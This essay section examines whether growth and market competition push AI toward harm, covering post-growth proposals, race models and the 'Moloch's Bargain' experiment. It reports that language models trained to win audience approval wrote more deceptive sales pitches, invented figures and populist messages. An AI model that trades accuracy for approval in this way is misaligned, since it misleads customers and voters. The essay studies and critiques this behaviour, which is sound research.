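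Some critics of growth also deny that it is unavoidable. Lawn (2025), in *Growth is always a choice and never an imperative*, argues that growth improves welfare only until an economy reaches a certain size, and that nothing forces a country to grow beyond it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Does Capitalism Require Endless Growth?* argues that capitalist economies tend towards a steady state once people have most of what they want. Rosa's theory therefore probably doesn't hold for every capitalist economy. The narrower claim that competition forces firms to adopt new technology is more convincing, and it applies directly to AI companies and trading firms.

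### Post-growth proposals for AI

In AI research, the "alignment problem" is the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the economy has a similar problem. In its view, if the economy's goal is endless growth, companies will train AI to pursue growth too, harming people. The paper's remedies come from post-growth economics, which holds that wealthy countries should aim for well-being, equality and sustainability instead of a larger GDP.

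One proposal is to replace the single maximum with several thresholds that a plan must meet at once. The thresholds come from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring sets minimum levels for needs such as health and education, and its outer ring sets limits on environmental pressures such as climate change. For example, a plan might have to score at least 50 on both health and education without energy use exceeding 100.

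| Plan | Health | Education | Health plus education | Energy use | Meets every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 135 | 90 | No |
| B | 55 | 55 | 110 | 90 | Yes |
| C | 80 | 80 | 160 | 130 | No |

An optimiser that maximises the sum of health and education would choose plan C, but only plan B is acceptable. Unlike logarithmic rewards, thresholds do not let a large gain in one area make up for a shortfall in another.

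O'Neill and his co-authors find it "harder to imagine" an AI with this goal turning everything into paperclips. That is plausible if the AI respects the limits on resources, since seizing factories would use energy. But an agent that aims for "enough" can still expand to make success more certain. The thresholds would also prevent only the kinds of harm someone had thought to list.

They also propose caps on energy and computing to counter the rebound effect, in which people use a technology more because it has become more efficient. If a data centre halves the energy needed for each query, but lower prices triple the number of queries, its total energy use rises by half. A cap would prevent that rise, while a tax on environmental damage would only discourage it.

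Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, models why efficiency may not be enough on its own. Production grows at a rate *r*. Experience reduces the energy needed per unit as total past production rises, with a strength *λ* between 0 and 1, and other innovation reduces it at a rate *h*. In the long run, energy use changes each year by about

(1 − *λ*) × *r* − *h*

If *λ* is 0.3 and *h* is 1%, energy use rises by 1.1% a year when production grows by 3%, but falls by 0.3% a year when it grows by 1%. Experience alone can never offset growth, because *λ* is less than 1. Efficiency also eventually reaches a physical limit. Pueyo's model applies to energy a pattern that researchers have observed mainly in monetary costs, so it is a reason to doubt that efficiency will offset growth, not a forecast.

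O'Neill and colleagues also suggest changing who owns AI, either by turning the main laboratories into collectively owned non-profits or by developing AI in an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A non-profit laboratory would still have a reason to race if it believed it could do the most good by being first. A shared international laboratory would do more to reduce competition, provided the countries with the strongest AI companies joined.

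Finally, they prefer tools that help people solve specific problems over agents that make decisions for people. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has sped up research without acting on its own. But a tool is slower than an agent if a person has to approve every step, so a company that sold only tools could lose customers to one that sold agents.

O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. They turn five earlier studies into scenarios for world income up to 2050, ranging from explosive growth to human extinction. They also compare 417 occupations and find that automation once threatened mainly less satisfying jobs, a pattern that recent AI has weakened or even reversed. None of these analyses tests whether thresholds, caps or new owners would make AI safer. Their claim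 that AI would be much less risky in a post-growth economy rests on argument, and no such economy exists to test it against.

### Training language models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the narrower claim that training AI to succeed in a market makes it less honest. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

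For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

They compared each trained model with its original on new items and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception. For sales, deception meant anything likely to count as an unfair or deceptive business practice. For elections and social media, it meant figures not in the source. The table shows the results for text feedback.

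| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

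The most dramatic result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but only from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. One of these posts raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures. Populist language in campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common, but stayed below 2%.

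The paper's abstract makes the trade-off in sales look steeper than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar details instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation in sales pitches and populism in campaign statements still rose, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3%. But invented figures in campaign statements did not rise on average, and on social media they fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Their choices confirm that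 the pitches became more persuasive, but not that deception was the reason.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because each model learned by competing with its own drafts. A monopolist that trained its sales agent on customers' approval might get the same result. The result more likely came from the objective, which rewarded approval whether or not a message was accurate. A company could add a penalty for false claims, but it might then lose sales to a rival that didn't add one.

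### When one firm holds back

Suppose two firms use AI agents to sell similar products. Each can train its agent to be accurate or to win by any means. The table gives their annual profits in millions of pounds, listing the first firm's profit first.

| | Second firm is accurate | Second firm wins at any cost |
|---|---|---|
| First firm is accurate | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
| First firm wins at any cost | 60, 35 | 40, 40 |

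An aggressive agent takes customers from the rival firm, but it also leads to refunds and makes buyers trust both firms less. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two notification apps, so each firm ends up with 40 when it could have had 50 if both held back. A firm that holds back alone earns only 35, and many of its customers go to the aggressive rival anyway.

A shared rule solves the problem if the expected fine for breaking it exceeds the gain, which is £10 million for a firm that cheats while its rival obeys. If a regulator catches 80% of cheats, any fine above £12.5 million is enough. If it catches only 20%, the fine must exceed £50 million, a whole year's profit for an honest firm. The rule must also cover every major competitor and every important way of cheating. If it banned only false claims, the firms could continue the same contest with misleading ones.

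The firms might stay accurate without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each stays accurate until the other cheats, then switches permanently to an aggressive agent. A firm that cheats gains £10 million once and loses £10 million in every later year, so staying accurate is the better choice if it values a pound of next year's profit at more than 50p today. This works only if each firm can see the other's behaviour, and it could fail if a single victory might end the competition.

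AI laboratories may be competing for a victory of that kind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories, each of which improves its chance of winning the prize for leading by moving faster, but considers only its own share of the danger. In the model, a rule common to all three reduces the risk much more than restraint by one laboratory. Removing the prize closes over 90% of the gap between racing and coordination, but only 39% if each laboratory already considers the danger to everyone. An accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it lets laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for research.

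In the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two firms interested only in profit would slow down voluntarily, given that a disaster would put both out of business. In one arrangement, the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond the level known to be safe, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. But racing can also be a stable outcome, even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

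Companies may also be better off without a shared safety rule. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies earn 1 point each per round if both develop AI safely and 2 points each if neither does. Both are better off developing safely only if always developing unsafely carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. Below that level, the companies would have a reason to oppose a shared rule, even if the public bore most of the harm.

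Competition can improve safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models several companies that build products on one supplier's language model. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of a safer model. A supplier can also restrain all its customers at once. For example, OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election material, although it had no comparable block on training models for sales or social media.

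### The case for growth

Accelerationists reject this kind of restraint. O'Neill and colleagues describe effective accelerationism, a movement popular in Silicon Valley, as promoting fast, unconstrained technological development, especially of AI, to solve global problems. They take the movement's main arguments from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which the investor Marc Andreessen argues, among other things, that everything good comes from growth, that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, and that human wants are infinite. Accelerationists also want intelligence and energy use to drive each other upwards without limit, which makes escalation an explicit goal. The Breakthrough Institute, which also defends capitalism, disagrees that wants are infinite and expects demand to level off by itself.

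The economist Wim Naudé considers it "far-fetched" that a degrowth economy could produce the technology needed to deal with ecological and social crises. He also warns of a zero-sum society based on redistribution instead of production. If an economy grows from 100 to 110, a government can give the extra 10 to the poorest people without making anyone else poorer. If it stays at 100, the government has to take the 10 from someone, who will probably resist.

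Restraint can also lead to deaths. Suppose AI would lead to a medicine that saves 100,000 people a year, and a pause delays it by two years, so that 200,000 more people die. If the pause also removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people, it saves a million lives on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, the pause saves only 100,000 lives on average, fewer than are lost by delaying the medicine. Two people could agree that every life matters equally and still disagree about the pause, because nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster well.

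Post-growth researchers reply that they are not against progress. Rosa and colleagues say it would be "sheer madness" to refuse growth while many poorer countries face scarcity. They want a society that can grow when people need it to but doesn't depend on growth for its stability. They also point out that unemployment and poverty can rise even while the economy grows. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the main obstacles to stopping climate change are political, and that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met. These replies are more convincing about consumption in wealthy countries than about medicine, because people in every country still die of diseases that nobody can cure.

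### Setting and enforcing a cap

Even people who want a cap may struggle to choose one. A fixed cap on computing would restrict AI less each year as engineers learned to do more with the same amount. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the smallest model that could reach a given score on a broad knowledge test halved in size about every 3.3 months between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, a model with the same score could be a twelfth of the size after a year. The estimate rests on only five models, but it suggests that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, probably against strong opposition from the companies. A cap on energy would still limit environmental damage, but it too would restrict what AI can do less each year.

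A tax avoids the need to choose an exact quantity, but it may not stop a race. If being first is worth £1 billion to a company, the company will still pay a tax of £100 million.

Some limits would be easier to enforce than others. Regulators can find large data centres and measure their electricity use. A rule to slow research would be much harder to enforce, because regulators would have to check how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and developing its next model. Companies could also move their work to a country with no cap.

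An agreement among the companies could conflict with competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that American authorities judge certain joint ventures and technical standards under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harms. A pact to delay better products might not qualify for that treatment.

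Rosa and his co-authors say they are far from having a coherent model of the economic democracy they propose, and they find it hard to see who could carry out such a complex reform. A rule that applied only to a few AI laboratories would need far fewer people to agree, but it would leave the pressure to grow in place everywhere else.
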